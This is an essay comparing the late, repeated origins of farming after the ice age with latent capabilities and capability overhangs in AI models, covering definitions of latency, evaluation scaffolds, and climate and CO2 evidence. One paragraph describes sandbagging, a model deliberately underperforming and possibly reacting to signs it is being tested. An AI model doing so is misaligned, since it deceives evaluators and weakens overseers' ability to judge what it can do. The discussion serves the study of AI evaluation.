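# Latent capability and environment: the late origin of farming as a model for AI capability overhangs

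## The long gap before farming and the AI question it is used for

About 11,500 years ago, people in Southwest Asia began to change from living on wild plants and animals to living on crops and herds. Over the next several thousand years, people in other parts of the world did the same independently. *Homo sapiens* had already existed for about 300,000 years when farming began, and archaeologists have long argued over why it started so late and then started so many times. One answer is that people had long been capable of farming, but their surroundings, above all the climate, had to change before they could use that ability. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), this episode serves as a model for the idea that a system may be able to do much more than it does under the conditions in which people usually run or test it.

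### From the first modern humans to the first villages

The oldest fossils that most specialists assign to our species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old, according to *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco*. The assignment has been disputed because the bones mix archaic and modern features. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* lists earlier interpretations, including one that the fossils were African Neanderthals only 40,000 years old.

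For most of the time since then, people lived in Africa and at its edge. Every securely dated *Homo sapiens* fossil older than 90,000 years comes from Africa or the gateway to Asia, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*. The Climate Chronicles, a podcast on climate history, dates the start of the dispersal that populated the rest of the world to about 60,000 years ago. The world was then in the last ice age, one of the long cold periods of the Pleistocene epoch. The cold peaked about 22,000 years ago. The climate then warmed, with sharp interruptions, and the Holocene, the warm and stable epoch that includes all recorded history, began about 11,700 years ago.

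Village life is a little older than that, at least in the Levant. By about 13,000 years ago the Natufians, who foraged there and did not yet farm, were spending part of each year in villages. The Climate Chronicles describes how they stored wild grain in pits and baked bread from it.

### Cultivation, domestication and farming

When farming began depends on what counts as farming, and archaeologists distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine (2021), in *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects*, define cultivation as deliberately intervening in the life of a species, by tilling, planting and harvesting, to make it grow better. Domestication is a genetic change in the plant or animal that benefits the farmer and would handicap the species in its original habitat. Agriculture, or farming, is large-scale cultivation by people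 who have come to depend on it for food.

Wheat shows how the three fit together. The ripe ear of wild wheat shatters and scatters its seed, which helps the plant reproduce but makes the grain hard to gather. A few mutant plants keep their grain. When people cut the stalks and sow part of the harvest, they unintentionally sow a growing share of mutants, until the crop can no longer spread its own seed. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) estimates that this took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years in wheat, barley and rice. Throughout that period people were cultivating plants that were still partly or wholly wild, and in the regions with good records they also kept eating a lot of wild food.

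Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that people can cultivate a plant that never evolves domestic traits, and argue that such traits can also evolve without cultivation. Dogs were domesticated without farming. Foragers were living with them in the late Pleistocene, before anyone depended on a crop. At Ohalo II, an ice-age camp on the shore of the Sea of Galilee, people even seem to have grown edible grasses on a small scale about 23,000 years ago. Nobody has found a Pleistocene population that lived by farming, but that is a narrower absence than a lack of any cultivation or domestication, and the difference matters for any claim about what ice-age people could or could not do.

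### The independent origins

Southwest Asia has the earliest farming on record. In a chapter of the volume by Schultz and colleagues, Dorian Fuller and Tim Denham date the domestication of its wheats, barley, lentils, peas, chickpeas, broad beans and flax to between about 11,500 and 9,000 years ago, and that of rice in southern China to between about 9,000 and 6,000 years ago. In northern China the crop was millet. Excavators at one site there recovered fifteen charred grains with domestic features from a deposit about 10,000 years old, but that age comes from other seeds in the deposit, according to *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*. *Multiple waves of westward dry-land agriculture expansions along the East Silk Road* gives dates for the millet itself at Dadiwan, to the west, where the oldest grains are about 7,900 years old.

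Farming in the Americas began nearly as early. *Future-Proofing Agriculture* dates squash growing in Mexico to about 10,000 years ago, and *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates the first domestication of maize there to about 9,000 years ago. People on the South American coast had domestic squash and beans by 10,000 years ago, while potato and quinoa growing expanded in the Andes only around 7,000 years ago, according to *The Evolution of Agrarian Landscapes in the Tropical Andes*. For New Guinea, World History Encyclopedia's *Origins of World Agriculture* gives a rough range of 8,000 to 10,000 years ago.

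Farming began much later in other regions. Sorghum became a crop in the savannah of eastern Sudan around 4000 BC, according to *Millets*, a food-science review. The economist Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, dates the first domestic crops of eastern North America to 4,500 years ago. According to *The sleeping crops of eastern North America*, farmers there grew native plants well before they took up maize, which is a good reason to count the region as a separate origin of farming.

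The number of origins depends on how strictly one defines "independent". Matranga uses seven: the Fertile Crescent, northern China, southern China, sub-Saharan Africa, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. Larson and colleagues count at least eleven regions and find the evidence clustered in two periods, from 12,000 to 9,000 and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Fuller and Denham count at least 14 and perhaps 23. A people who domesticated a local plant may have got the idea from neighbours who already had crops, and charred seeds are seldom enough to tell. Seven is the cautious figure, and it is enough for the argument about latent ability.

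### How long was the wait?

If our species is 300,000 years old, the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago, covers about 4% of its history. Larson and colleagues, writing when our species was usually dated to 200,000 years ago, similarly said that people had lived by hunting and gathering for more than 95% of their history.

The percentage is only as reliable as its starting point, though, and a skeleton close to ours does not guarantee a mind close to ours. The rounded braincase of living people appeared later than their other features, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago by common estimates, and researchers still dispute when modern minds appeared. If the relevant ability arrived with that change, or with the dispersal from Africa, the delay to explain is much shorter.

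| Count from | Years ago | Share of the time that falls in the Holocene | Wait until the first farmers, 11,500 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebel Irhoud fossils | 300,000 | 4% | 288,500 years |
| Older date for the species | 200,000 | 6% | 188,500 years |
| Modern brain shape, early estimate | 100,000 | 12% | 88,500 years |
| Dispersal from Africa | 60,000 | 20% | 48,500 years |
| Modern brain shape, late estimate | 35,000 | 33% | 23,500 years |

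By the last three counts, the whole gap before farming falls within a single ice age. By the first two, people also lived through an earlier warm period, around 125,000 years ago, and left no sign of farming during it.

A rough calculation suggests that the shorter count weakens the puzzle a good deal. If each of the seven origins had been equally likely to fall at any moment in the past 300,000 years, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would fall in the Holocene would be 0.039 to the seventh power, or about one in seven billion. That figure overstates the improbability, because three of the seven origins are in the Americas, which people reached only late in the last ice age. For the other four alone, the chance is about one in 430,000. If the count starts 35,000 years ago instead, the chance for those four rises to about one in 80.

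A shared cause looks likely on any count, and on the long counts the bunching of origins is very hard to explain without one. But the calculation cannot identify the cause. A change of climate would bunch the origins together, and so would anything that had been building up on every continent at once, such as population or the stock of inherited skills.

### The same question about AI models

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, its developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the program gets better at continuing text and, later, at carrying out tasks. The weights stop changing when training ends, so everyone who then uses that version of the model is using the same weights.

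The model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The prompt is the text someone gives it to work from. On its own the model can only produce more text, so developers often connect it to tools such as a search engine, a calculator, or a system for running code. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, stores notes, and controls when the model can try again. All of this uses tokens, and the inference budget is the number of tokens the model may read and produce on one task. An evaluation is a test consisting of a set of tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a score.

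Suppose a tester has the accounts of 100 small shops, each with one planted error, and wants to know how many of the errors a certain model can find. In the first run, she pastes each ledger into the prompt, provides no tools, and sets a budget just large enough for one reading and a short answer. The model finds 22 errors. In the second run, she uses the same weights, but the scaffold lets the model open the ledger in a spreadsheet program, add up the columns, compare them with the bank statements, and check its answer before submitting it, on a budget forty times as large. It finds 81. Someone who saw only the first score would call the model poor at bookkeeping, which is true only under the conditions of the first run.

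In this comparison, ice-age people are like the model in the first run because they had the ability to farm, but their environment kept it from showing. When the environment changed, the ability appeared in one region after another, with no change in the people themselves. A latent capability is an ability that a system has without needing to be altered but does not display under its usual conditions. People who write about AI call the gap between what a system could do and what it is seen or used to do a capability overhang, though the term covers several different things.

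Each part of that account could be wrong, starting with the claim that the capacity was already there. In the bookkeeping example, the tester can confirm that nothing inside the model changed between the runs by comparing the weights number by number. For humans, by contrast, the claim that capacity stayed the same is an inference from bones and tools, across a period when both genes and culture were changing. Farming is also a poor measure of mental ability. Schultz and colleagues count at least 15 separate origins of agriculture among insects, including ants that raise fungus underground, so the absence of farming among human foragers is weak evidence that they lacked any mental ability.

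If people already had the capacity to farm, something else must have been missing. Schultz and colleagues list conditions that probably all have to hold before agriculture can evolve, among them foragers who bring food back to a central place, a plant or animal suited to domestication, a way of passing on what one generation has learned, and a fairly stable climate. Climate is the favourite candidate for the missing condition, because ice-age climates were dry and erratic and the air held little carbon dioxide for plants to grow on. A warmer and wetter world may have made farming possible for people who could not have managed it before, in which case the change in climate was an enabling condition. Alternatively, spells of cold and drought may have acted as a pressure, making farming necessary for people who could have farmed all along but had no reason to. In the AI case, the tester's spreadsheet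 program was an enabling condition. If the model had had the spreadsheet from the start but had never been asked for more than a guess, it would have lacked pressure instead.

An observer during the ice age would have struggled to tell that humans could farm. Someone who visited every human camp on Earth 30,000 years ago would have found no farms, and would still have found none 10,000 years later. There would have been hints, such as stones for grinding wild seeds, but such hints are hard to interpret even with hindsight. People at Toda Cave in southern Uzbekistan were cutting wild barley with sickle blades at least 9,200 years ago, and according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Discovery of Wild Cereal Foraging* (2025), the excavators are still working out whether they had also begun to plant it. The ice-age observer could not have moved foragers into the Holocene to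 see what they would do there. An AI tester can rerun the same weights the same afternoon with different tools and a larger budget, but only with tools and scaffolds that already exist.

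## What it means for a capability to be latent

The ice-age foragers and the bookkeeping model supposedly both had an ability before anyone saw them use it. People can say that of almost anything that later does something new, so "latent" needs a definition that allows the claim to be false.

### A definition

Let m be the system, which may be a person, a population or a trained model. Let c be the conditions, meaning everything outside the system that could affect the result, such as the tools within reach, the time allowed, the wording of the question or the weather. Let s(m, c) be the success rate, the share of tasks of a given kind that m completes under c. In the bookkeeping example, s was 0.22 in the first run and 0.81 in the second. A capability is latent in m, relative to a set of conditions C, if four things hold:

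1. s(m, u) is low, where u stands for the usual conditions.
2. s(m, c) is high for at least one c in C.
3. m is the same system in both cases.
4. c does not supply the answer.

"Low" and "high" should be defined with numbers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning in language models, sets one threshold just above zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one above which success is reliable. Many tasks fall between the two. By that standard, the bookkeeping model's ability was only partly latent, since it found 22 of the errors on its first run.

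Philosophers have long distinguished between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing on the service line with a racquet and ball. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she still has the general ability but lacks the specific one. A system with a latent capability is in the same position. The article also describes a crystal glass stuffed with packing foam, which is still fragile although it would survive a blow. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's fragility. If the ice-age climate was all that stopped people from farming, it masked their ability to farm in a similar way.

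In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to machines, using infants as an example. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Firestone wants researchers to allow for similar limits on a machine's performance before they conclude from a failure that it lacks a capacity.

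Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. "Ideal" can cover many different conditions, so anyone who uses the definition above has to name the set C.

### Why each clause is needed

Without the first clause, every ability already observed would count as latent. The second requires a high success rate because a single success may be luck. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will eventually print the right answer to any question, yet it has almost no abilities. They suggest that most practitioners use a definition close to the second clause, on which a model is able to do something if, in some set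 of background conditions, it does it reliably across a range of questions.

The order of that definition matters, because the same set of conditions has to apply to every question. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a tester who could choose new conditions for each question could tell a model to output 57 no matter what she asks, then ask for 23 + 34 and credit it with the ability to add.

The fourth clause is there because even a single arrangement can pass answers to the system. Harding and Sharadin treat a prompting strategy as any rule that turns a question into an input for the model. One such rule would add the two numbers itself and write the total into the prompt. The model could then get every sum right just by copying.

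Helping a model is different from giving it the answer, though the line between them can be hard to draw. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of language models that also process images, breaks a task into steps that depend on one another. It tests each step without help, with the correct results of the earlier steps, and with false ones. If a model fails a step unaided but passes when given the correct earlier results, the weakness was in an earlier step. The aided score is then fair evidence about that step but poor evidence about the whole task, because the tester supplied the earlier results.

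A model can also score high by using a different ability from the one being tested. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to reliably sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the model relied partly on actors' names, and replacing a name with that of an actor who usually appeared in the opposite kind of review often changed the model's classification. The tasks used to determine s therefore have to include cases where the shortcut and the real ability give different answers.

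Writers on AI most often overlook the third clause, that m stays the same. Image-recognition networks tend to classify by texture, so many of them label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the object, and those networks classified by shape. Because training changes the weights, the experiment showed that networks of this design can learn to use shape. It does not support Firestone's inference that networks could have used shape all along and had merely lacked an environment that called for it.

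Millière and Rathkopf describe a language model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the tester allows before it answers. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". The weights stayed the same throughout, and the extra rounds contained no information about glow sticks. All four clauses hold, at least for that sentence.

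*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering is a borderline case because it leaves the model's weights unchanged but alters its internal activity while it runs.

### Not trying, and trying to fail

A system can have a low success rate because it rarely attempts the task or because its attempts usually fail. Its success rate is s = a × p, where a is the share of occasions on which it attempts the task and p is the share of attempts that succeed. If half of all foraging bands try to live by planting and 2% of those succeed, one band in a hundred farms. The result is the same if only 2% try and half of those succeed, so an archaeologist who counts farms cannot tell the two cases apart. An enabling condition, such as a longer growing season,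 raises p, while pressure, such as hunger, raises a.

Tests on animals have the same problem. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether it uses its reflection to find and remove the mark. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself but fail the test because it has no interest in removing the mark.

Many philosophers have thought that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried, and Harding and Sharadin build their account of model capabilities on a version of this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Keith Lehrer, who imagines a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The man would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose. A system can likewise fail to try for internal reasons that no ordinary incentive will change, and it is then doubtful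 whether it has the ability.

A pupil who wants to stay in the easier class may deliberately do badly on a test, and a model may deliberately give poor answers, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The score looks the same as it would for a latent capability, but this is concealment, because nothing outside the pupil or the model is missing. A wider search through C gives a tester a better chance of finding a merely latent capability, since the model isn't hiding it. A model that withholds a capability may be reacting to signs that it is being tested, in which case another hundred tests it can recognise would add little.

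### Four processes that look alike

Suppose foragers live in a valley at one date and farmers live there a thousand years later. At least four processes could have caused the change, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Process | In the valley | In an AI model | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | The same people plant crops once the seasons allow it, with skills they already had | The tester adds a tool or a larger budget | A fresh copy of the old system succeeds at once in the new conditions |
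| Learning | People work out how to farm by trial and error and teach their children | Practice on the task adjusts the weights | Success grows with experience, and a fresh copy starts again from the bottom |
| Selecting among variants | Families who already planted outgrow the others | A developer trains many versions and keeps the best | The individuals stay the same and their proportions change |
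| Changing the system | A new gene spreads that affects how people think | A developer adds a new component or swaps in another model | The system differs inside, for reasons other than practice at the task |

Real cases often mix these. Worked examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, but they may still teach it something during the run. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models did as well as people or better when given a few examples in the prompt. A handful of examples can hardly teach the grammar of nested clauses from scratch, so most of the gain probably came from revealing an ability the models already had.

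### Barley that grew larger before it changed

Archaeologists have made the same mistake with plants. They have often taken large grains at early sites as a sign of selection under cultivation. They reasoned that when people tilled the soil, seeds ended up deeper, where large ones coped better, so the crop evolved larger grains over generations.

Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, tested this on barley from Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two sites 25 km apart in southern Jordan. Scars on the broken ears, which show whether the plant scattered its own seed, indicate wild barley at both sites about 11,000 years ago and domestic barley at el-Hemmeh by about 9,500 years ago. The team also measured 228 grains and found that the average grain at el-Hemmeh was already 2.40 mm broad in the early period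 and only 2.47 mm in the later one. The weeds found with the early grain are typical of untilled ground. The balance of carbon isotopes in a grain reflects how much water the plant had, and at el-Hemmeh the larger grains tended to come from better-watered plants.

Whitlam and colleagues conclude that the early large grains were a response to water, not an inherited result of tillage. Biologists call this plasticity, which *The taming of the weed* defines as the ability of an organism with a given genotype to take different forms. Here the genotype corresponds to m, water to c and grain size to s. Better growing conditions revealed a trait that the wild plant could already produce.

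Water accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in grain size at el-Hemmeh. Sharara's barley grew in wetter conditions than the early barley at el-Hemmeh, yet its grains averaged only 1.91 mm, which Whitlam and colleagues attribute to a local strain with inherited small grains. The later barley at el-Hemmeh also had more water than the early barley but was hardly larger. An earlier version of the study, *Developmental plasticity and genetic selection shaped cereal evolution in the Early Holocene*, presented the growth in size as a plastic response rather than a result of genetic selection, while the published paper finds both a plastic and a genetic component. A direct test would require growing the same seed in wet and dry soil, which is impossible with charred grain.

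Whitlam and colleagues also suggest that larger grains may have led people to manage the plants more closely. Closer management would have favoured ears that kept their seed, and selection for larger-grain genes would have come only after that. If so, the plants' latent capacity for larger grain was revealed first, and this set off the selection.

### Four hard cases

A pianist in a house without a piano fits the definition easily. Bring in a piano and she plays that evening.

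An infant can have a latent ability to learn the piano without having a latent ability to play it. If we put a piano in front of the infant, s for playing stays at zero. Ten years of lessons may raise it, but only by changing the player, so the third clause fails. The infant already has the ability to learn, which is a separate capability whose success rate is the share of children given lessons who end up playing.

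Someone who copies out the solution to a problem fails the fourth clause, because they were given the answer. A textbook that gives a general method and leaves the reader to apply it is harder to classify. It does not supply the answer, but a reader who can solve the problem afterwards has probably learned something, which puts the third clause in doubt.

Suppose a band of foragers from 30,000 years ago, during the ice age, found itself in the stable climate of the early Holocene Levant. In their first year they would almost certainly have kept foraging. They might well have been able to tend and sow a patch of wild grass, as the ice-age people at Ohalo II seem to have done, and to that extent they resemble the pianist. But living off crops took many generations of cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that build up beyond what any one person could invent, and the plants took millennia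 to become domesticated. By the time the band's descendants were farmers, their knowledge, way of life and crops would all have changed.

If m is the band as it stood, farming was no more latent in it than piano playing is in the infant. At most, the band had a latent capacity to develop farming. The bookkeeping model is much closer to the pianist, because it found the extra errors as soon as it had the spreadsheet and the larger budget. Comparing the band with the model therefore means comparing an ability to develop something with an ability to do it.

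### How an unused ability could come to exist

A latent capacity to develop farming still needs an evolutionary explanation. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the theory of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised this problem in 1869. Natural selection favours traits that are useful to an organism at the time, not traits that will only be useful later. Yet people who lived by foraging had brains about as large as those of European scholars, and Wallace thought their daily lives required only a fraction of that brainpower. He concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution, which dismayed Darwin.

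Wallace probably underestimated how mentally demanding foraging is. Foragers have to track animals, remember where hundreds of plants grow and when they ripen, and stay on good terms with their neighbours. But part of the puzzle remains, because foraging doesn't require algebra, yet the descendants of foragers can learn it.

*Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) introduced the term "exaptation" for a feature that has come into use for something other than what shaped it. Biologists had used "adaptation" both for a feature that natural selection built for its present role and for any feature that is useful now. An exaptation may have been an adaptation for another function, or it may have arisen without any direct help from selection, as shown in a table reproduced by the language-history blog hellog (2015). In the interview *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould gives the example of spandrels,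 the spaces left over in a building where arches meet. They make excellent places for pictures of the evangelists, but no architect put them there for that purpose.

On this account, foragers could have had all the mental abilities farming requires without any selection for farming, because planning for the seasons, knowing plants and teaching children are all useful to foragers too. That removes Wallace's reason for thinking that an unused ability could not exist. But exaptation concerns where a feature came from, so it gives no evidence that ice-age people had a latent ability to farm, which depends on what they could have done under other conditions.

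### The triviality objection

The second clause requires only one favourable set of conditions, and one can nearly always be found. Suppose we connect a light switch to a chess computer so that each flick plays the computer's next move. The switch now beats grandmasters, although the switch itself hasn't changed and the same setup works for every game. Similarly, if a problem's answer is a single token out of 50,000, UNIFORM has a 1 in 50,000 chance of guessing it at random. If the setting allows 150,000 guesses and checks each one, the chance of at least one correct answer is 95%. With a rich enough C, almost anything has almost any capability, so we learn nothing about a system when we are told that it has a latent capability.

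Philosophers face the same difficulty in defining ability. In one family of theories, having an ability means succeeding in some possible world that meets a condition C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a template rather than an analysis, because whether someone has an ability depends on what C is.

The fourth clause rules out the light switch, because the computer chooses the moves. Most real disputes are harder, because the setting contributes part of the performance. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match the average person on puzzles that show a change to one string of letters and ask for the matching change to another. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, scores fell. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a tool for running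 code. Whether that tool reveals an ability to reason by analogy or supplies part of it depends on whether counting is part of the ability, and we can't determine that from scores.

One way to stop C from growing without limit is to admit only conditions that require less than a set amount of money, time or expert labour, and to report the smallest amount at which s becomes high. Latency then comes in degrees, so a capability that appears after an afternoon's work on a prompt is less deeply latent than one that needs a year of engineering. But reaching a high s with few resources does not guarantee that the system did the work, since supplying an answer key takes almost none. The resources required can also fall, so a capability can come within reach without any change to the system. The measure has little use for the ice-age case, because nobody could have changed the climate with any amount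 of resources.

A control experiment can test how much the conditions contribute, including any answer key they contain. The experimenter runs a much weaker system w in the same conditions and calculates the difference, s(m, c) − s(w, c). If an old, small model with the same spreadsheet and budget finds 76 of the bookkeeping errors, the stronger model's 81 mostly reflects the setting. If it finds 9, most of the stronger model's score comes from its own ability. In the chess example, any other switch would play just as well as the first, so the difference is zero. Psychologists ran a roughly similar comparison with a chimpanzee called Nim, who grew up in a human family and received lessons in American Sign Language. Firestone reports that he learned some words and short phrases but, unlike children with similar experience, never acquired the grammar. The setting alone did not produce language.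 The method's weak point is the choice of w. A model that cannot even issue the command to open the spreadsheet will score near zero and make the other look better than it is, so it is safer to use several weak systems than one.

We can also say that the pair has the capability, instead of dividing the credit between its parts. Some philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend on a thing's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin take a similar view of scaffolds. They think the border of a model is largely a matter of convention, and that software which chains a model's calls together in complex ways is best treated as part of a new model. The pair is the right thing to study for someone who wants to know what people could do with a model after its release.

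The drawback of this view is that m need not have had any latent capability. A combination of people, wild cereals and dependable seasons did the farming in the early Holocene, and if the ice age lacked dependable seasons, it lacked that combination. Someone could therefore accept every date in the archaeological record and still deny that farming was ever latent in anyone.

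## Climate as the missing condition: the case that ice-age farming was impossible

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) make the best-known argument that the ice age lacked something farming needed. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, they argue that the climate of the last ice age kept everyone from living by farming, and that the more settled Holocene climate made it possible, after which competition between groups pushed nearly everyone towards it. Because their claim is about living by farming, evidence that people tended a patch of wild grass during the ice age would not refute it.

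### Temperature swings in ice and mud

Greenland's ice preserves old snowfall in layers. The ratio of heavy to light oxygen atoms in a layer varies with the temperature at the time, and the calcium shows how much dust was blowing in from dry land. Even in ice 80,000 years old, the layers can reveal an event that lasted little more than a decade. They show that the ice age climate was dusty and variable as well as cold. Warm and cold spells lasting centuries or millennia often began and ended abruptly, and there were also spikes that lasted a decade or two. Ditlevsen and colleagues separated variations on timescales longer than 150 years from shorter ones, and found that both kinds were much larger in the ice age than in the Holocene.

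Because nobody farms on the Greenland ice sheet, Richerson and colleagues also collected climate records from warmer places. Mud from the Santa Barbara Basin, off California, shows that sea temperature swung by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Organic matter on the floor of the Arabian Sea shows that the monsoon strengthened and weakened in step with Greenland's climate. Pollen from a lake in southern Italy shows that the share of trees in the landscape changed greatly within about a century.

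### Why swings would stop farming

Farmers depend on a few species, which is risky even now. Weather destroys perhaps 10% of the harvest in a typical country, and 10 to 40% in the various states of Mexico. Richerson and colleagues reason that if ice-age weather at farming latitudes was more variable than today's by as much as it was in Greenland, farmers would have suffered crippling losses in more years than not. Stored grain gets people through a winter, but it is little help against several failed harvests in a row. Foragers can spread the risk across more species. Californian peoples who lived on acorns gathered them from several species of oak, because a bad year for one was often a good year for another. Ice-age foragers would have had to draw on an even wider range of foods rather than specialise in a crop such as wheat.

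The slower swings would have caused a different problem, by interrupting the shift to a diet based mainly on plants. People making that shift have to replace the protein in meat, learn to deal with plant toxins, and reorganise the year's work and who does it, which takes many generations. The climate kept changing faster than wild plants could spread to areas that suited them, so a plant might have disappeared while a community was still coming to rely on it.

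The explanation therefore works only if farming takes longer to develop than the time between climate swings, but less time than modern people spent in the ice age. If farming developed faster than the climate changed, it would have appeared in every calm spell. If it needed more time than modern people had in the ice age, the lack of time would be enough to explain its absence, whatever the climate.

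The second half of this condition is easy to satisfy. In the fastest known case, people in Southwest Asia went from casual foraging to the farming village of Jarmo, in Iraq, in about 4,000 years. Farming, or at least intensive plant gathering, developed within 10,000 years almost everywhere except the coldest regions. People with modern behaviour had lived in the ice age for about 30,000 years, much longer than either period.

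Richerson and colleagues count about fifteen large climate deteriorations and recoveries in the last ice age, which they date from 80,000 to 11,600 years ago. That is one every 4,600 years on average, slightly longer than the fastest path to farming took. The argument that climate swings made ice-age farming impossible therefore also depends on smaller, faster swings, for which the evidence outside Greenland is thinner.

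### Less carbon dioxide

The other obstacle was a shortage of carbon dioxide, which plants need to build their tissues. The ice-age atmosphere held about 190 parts per million, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Fossil leaves from the ice age have more pores, which let in more carbon dioxide but also let out more water, and the climate was already dry. Richerson and colleagues cite two model estimates that plants and soils held 33% or 60% less carbon at the coldest point than in the Holocene. Less land would have suited crops, and the suitable patches would have been further apart, leaving people with fewer neighbours to learn from.

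In *Yield responses of wild C3 and C4 crop progenitors to sub-ambient CO2*, Cunniff, Jones and colleagues (2016) grew the wild relatives of four early crops in chambers with either ice-age or early Holocene levels of carbon dioxide. The higher Holocene level raised the grain yield of wild einkorn wheat by 48% and that of wild barley by 51%. About 25% more einkorn seeds and 37% more barley seeds also sprouted if the parent plants had grown at that level. The yields of the two millets rose much less, by 10% for broomcorn and 15% for foxtail, because millets concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves.

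The low carbon dioxide in ice-age air would have cut the grain from a stand of wheat or barley by about a third. The loss would have been serious, but a family could have made it up by planting 50% more land. Low carbon dioxide would also have reduced foragers' wild harvests, so it did not obviously favour gathering over planting. In northern China, where farming began early and millet was the first crop, the loss would have been only about a tenth.

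The experiment could overestimate or underestimate how much ice-age conditions limited plants. Cunniff and colleagues grew eight plants of each species at each carbon dioxide level for one generation, while ice-age plants had had thousands of generations to adapt. In an earlier study, thale cress grew 35% more after only five generations at low carbon dioxide. But the chambers left out the cold and drought of the ice age. When Piperno and colleagues changed both temperature and carbon dioxide for the wild ancestor of maize, it yielded 180% more seed in early Holocene conditions than in late ice-age ones.

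Some figures in this debate make the rise in CO2 at the end of the ice age look bigger than it was. *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* cites a finding that plants grow about half as much at 180 ppm as at 360, but the air did not reach 360 ppm until the 1990s. Low CO2 held down yields, but it may also have helped to create the crops themselves. *Seed size effects on plant establishment under low atmospheric CO2* suggests that the low levels of the past few million years favoured plants with large seeds, which are the ones early farmers would have noticed.

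### Was the rest of the world as erratic as Greenland?

The most damaging evidence against the 2001 argument is a later comparison of temperature records from around the world. In *Global patterns of declining temperature variability from Last Glacial Maximum to Holocene*, Rehfeld, Münch and colleagues used 28 records that cover both the coldest part of the ice age, from 27,000 to 19,000 years ago, and the past 8,000 years. They calculated the temperature variance, the average squared distance from the mean, for swings lasting between 500 and 1,750 years. The square root of the fall in variance roughly shows how much smaller the swings became.

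| Region | Fall in variance | Fall in the size of swings |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 73-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Northern mid-latitudes (20–50°N) | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Southern mid-latitudes (20–50°S) | 5.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Tropics | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| World outside Greenland | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold |

Richerson and colleagues had predicted crippling losses if the ice age made weather elsewhere more variable by as much as it did in Greenland. The increase elsewhere was smaller, at least for these slow swings. Their argument is strongest in the northern mid-latitudes, which include Southwest Asia and northern China. The fourfold change in the Santa Barbara Basin, in the same band, is close to the regional figure. The argument is weakest in the tropics, where temperatures were only slightly less steady in the ice age than afterwards, and where people in New Guinea and the Sudanese savannah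 later took up farming independently.

The comparison covers temperature swings over centuries, but rainfall and swings from one harvest to the next would matter most to farmers. For timescales of years to decades, Rehfeld and colleagues had to rely on climate models, in which variance falls only 1.28-fold, though the models may understate real variability. Matranga bases another climatic explanation on the contrast between summer and winter, which differs from year-to-year variability.

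Mud from Lake Suigetsu in Japan holds a detailed record of the climate at the end of the ice age. It settles in a dark and a light layer each year, so researchers can count the years and check the count by dating fallen leaves. Nakagawa, Tarasov and colleagues (2021), in *The spatio-temporal structure of the Lateglacial to early Holocene transition*, reconstructed temperatures from 510 pollen samples. The region warmed abruptly about 15,000 years ago, but its climate was unstable at first. It stabilized around 12,000 BC, or about 14,000 years ago, according to *Sediments from lake in Japan reveal stable climate* (2021), a summary from Nakagawa's university. The climate became unstable again during the Younger Dryas, a cold spell from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago, and then stabilized in the early Holocene.

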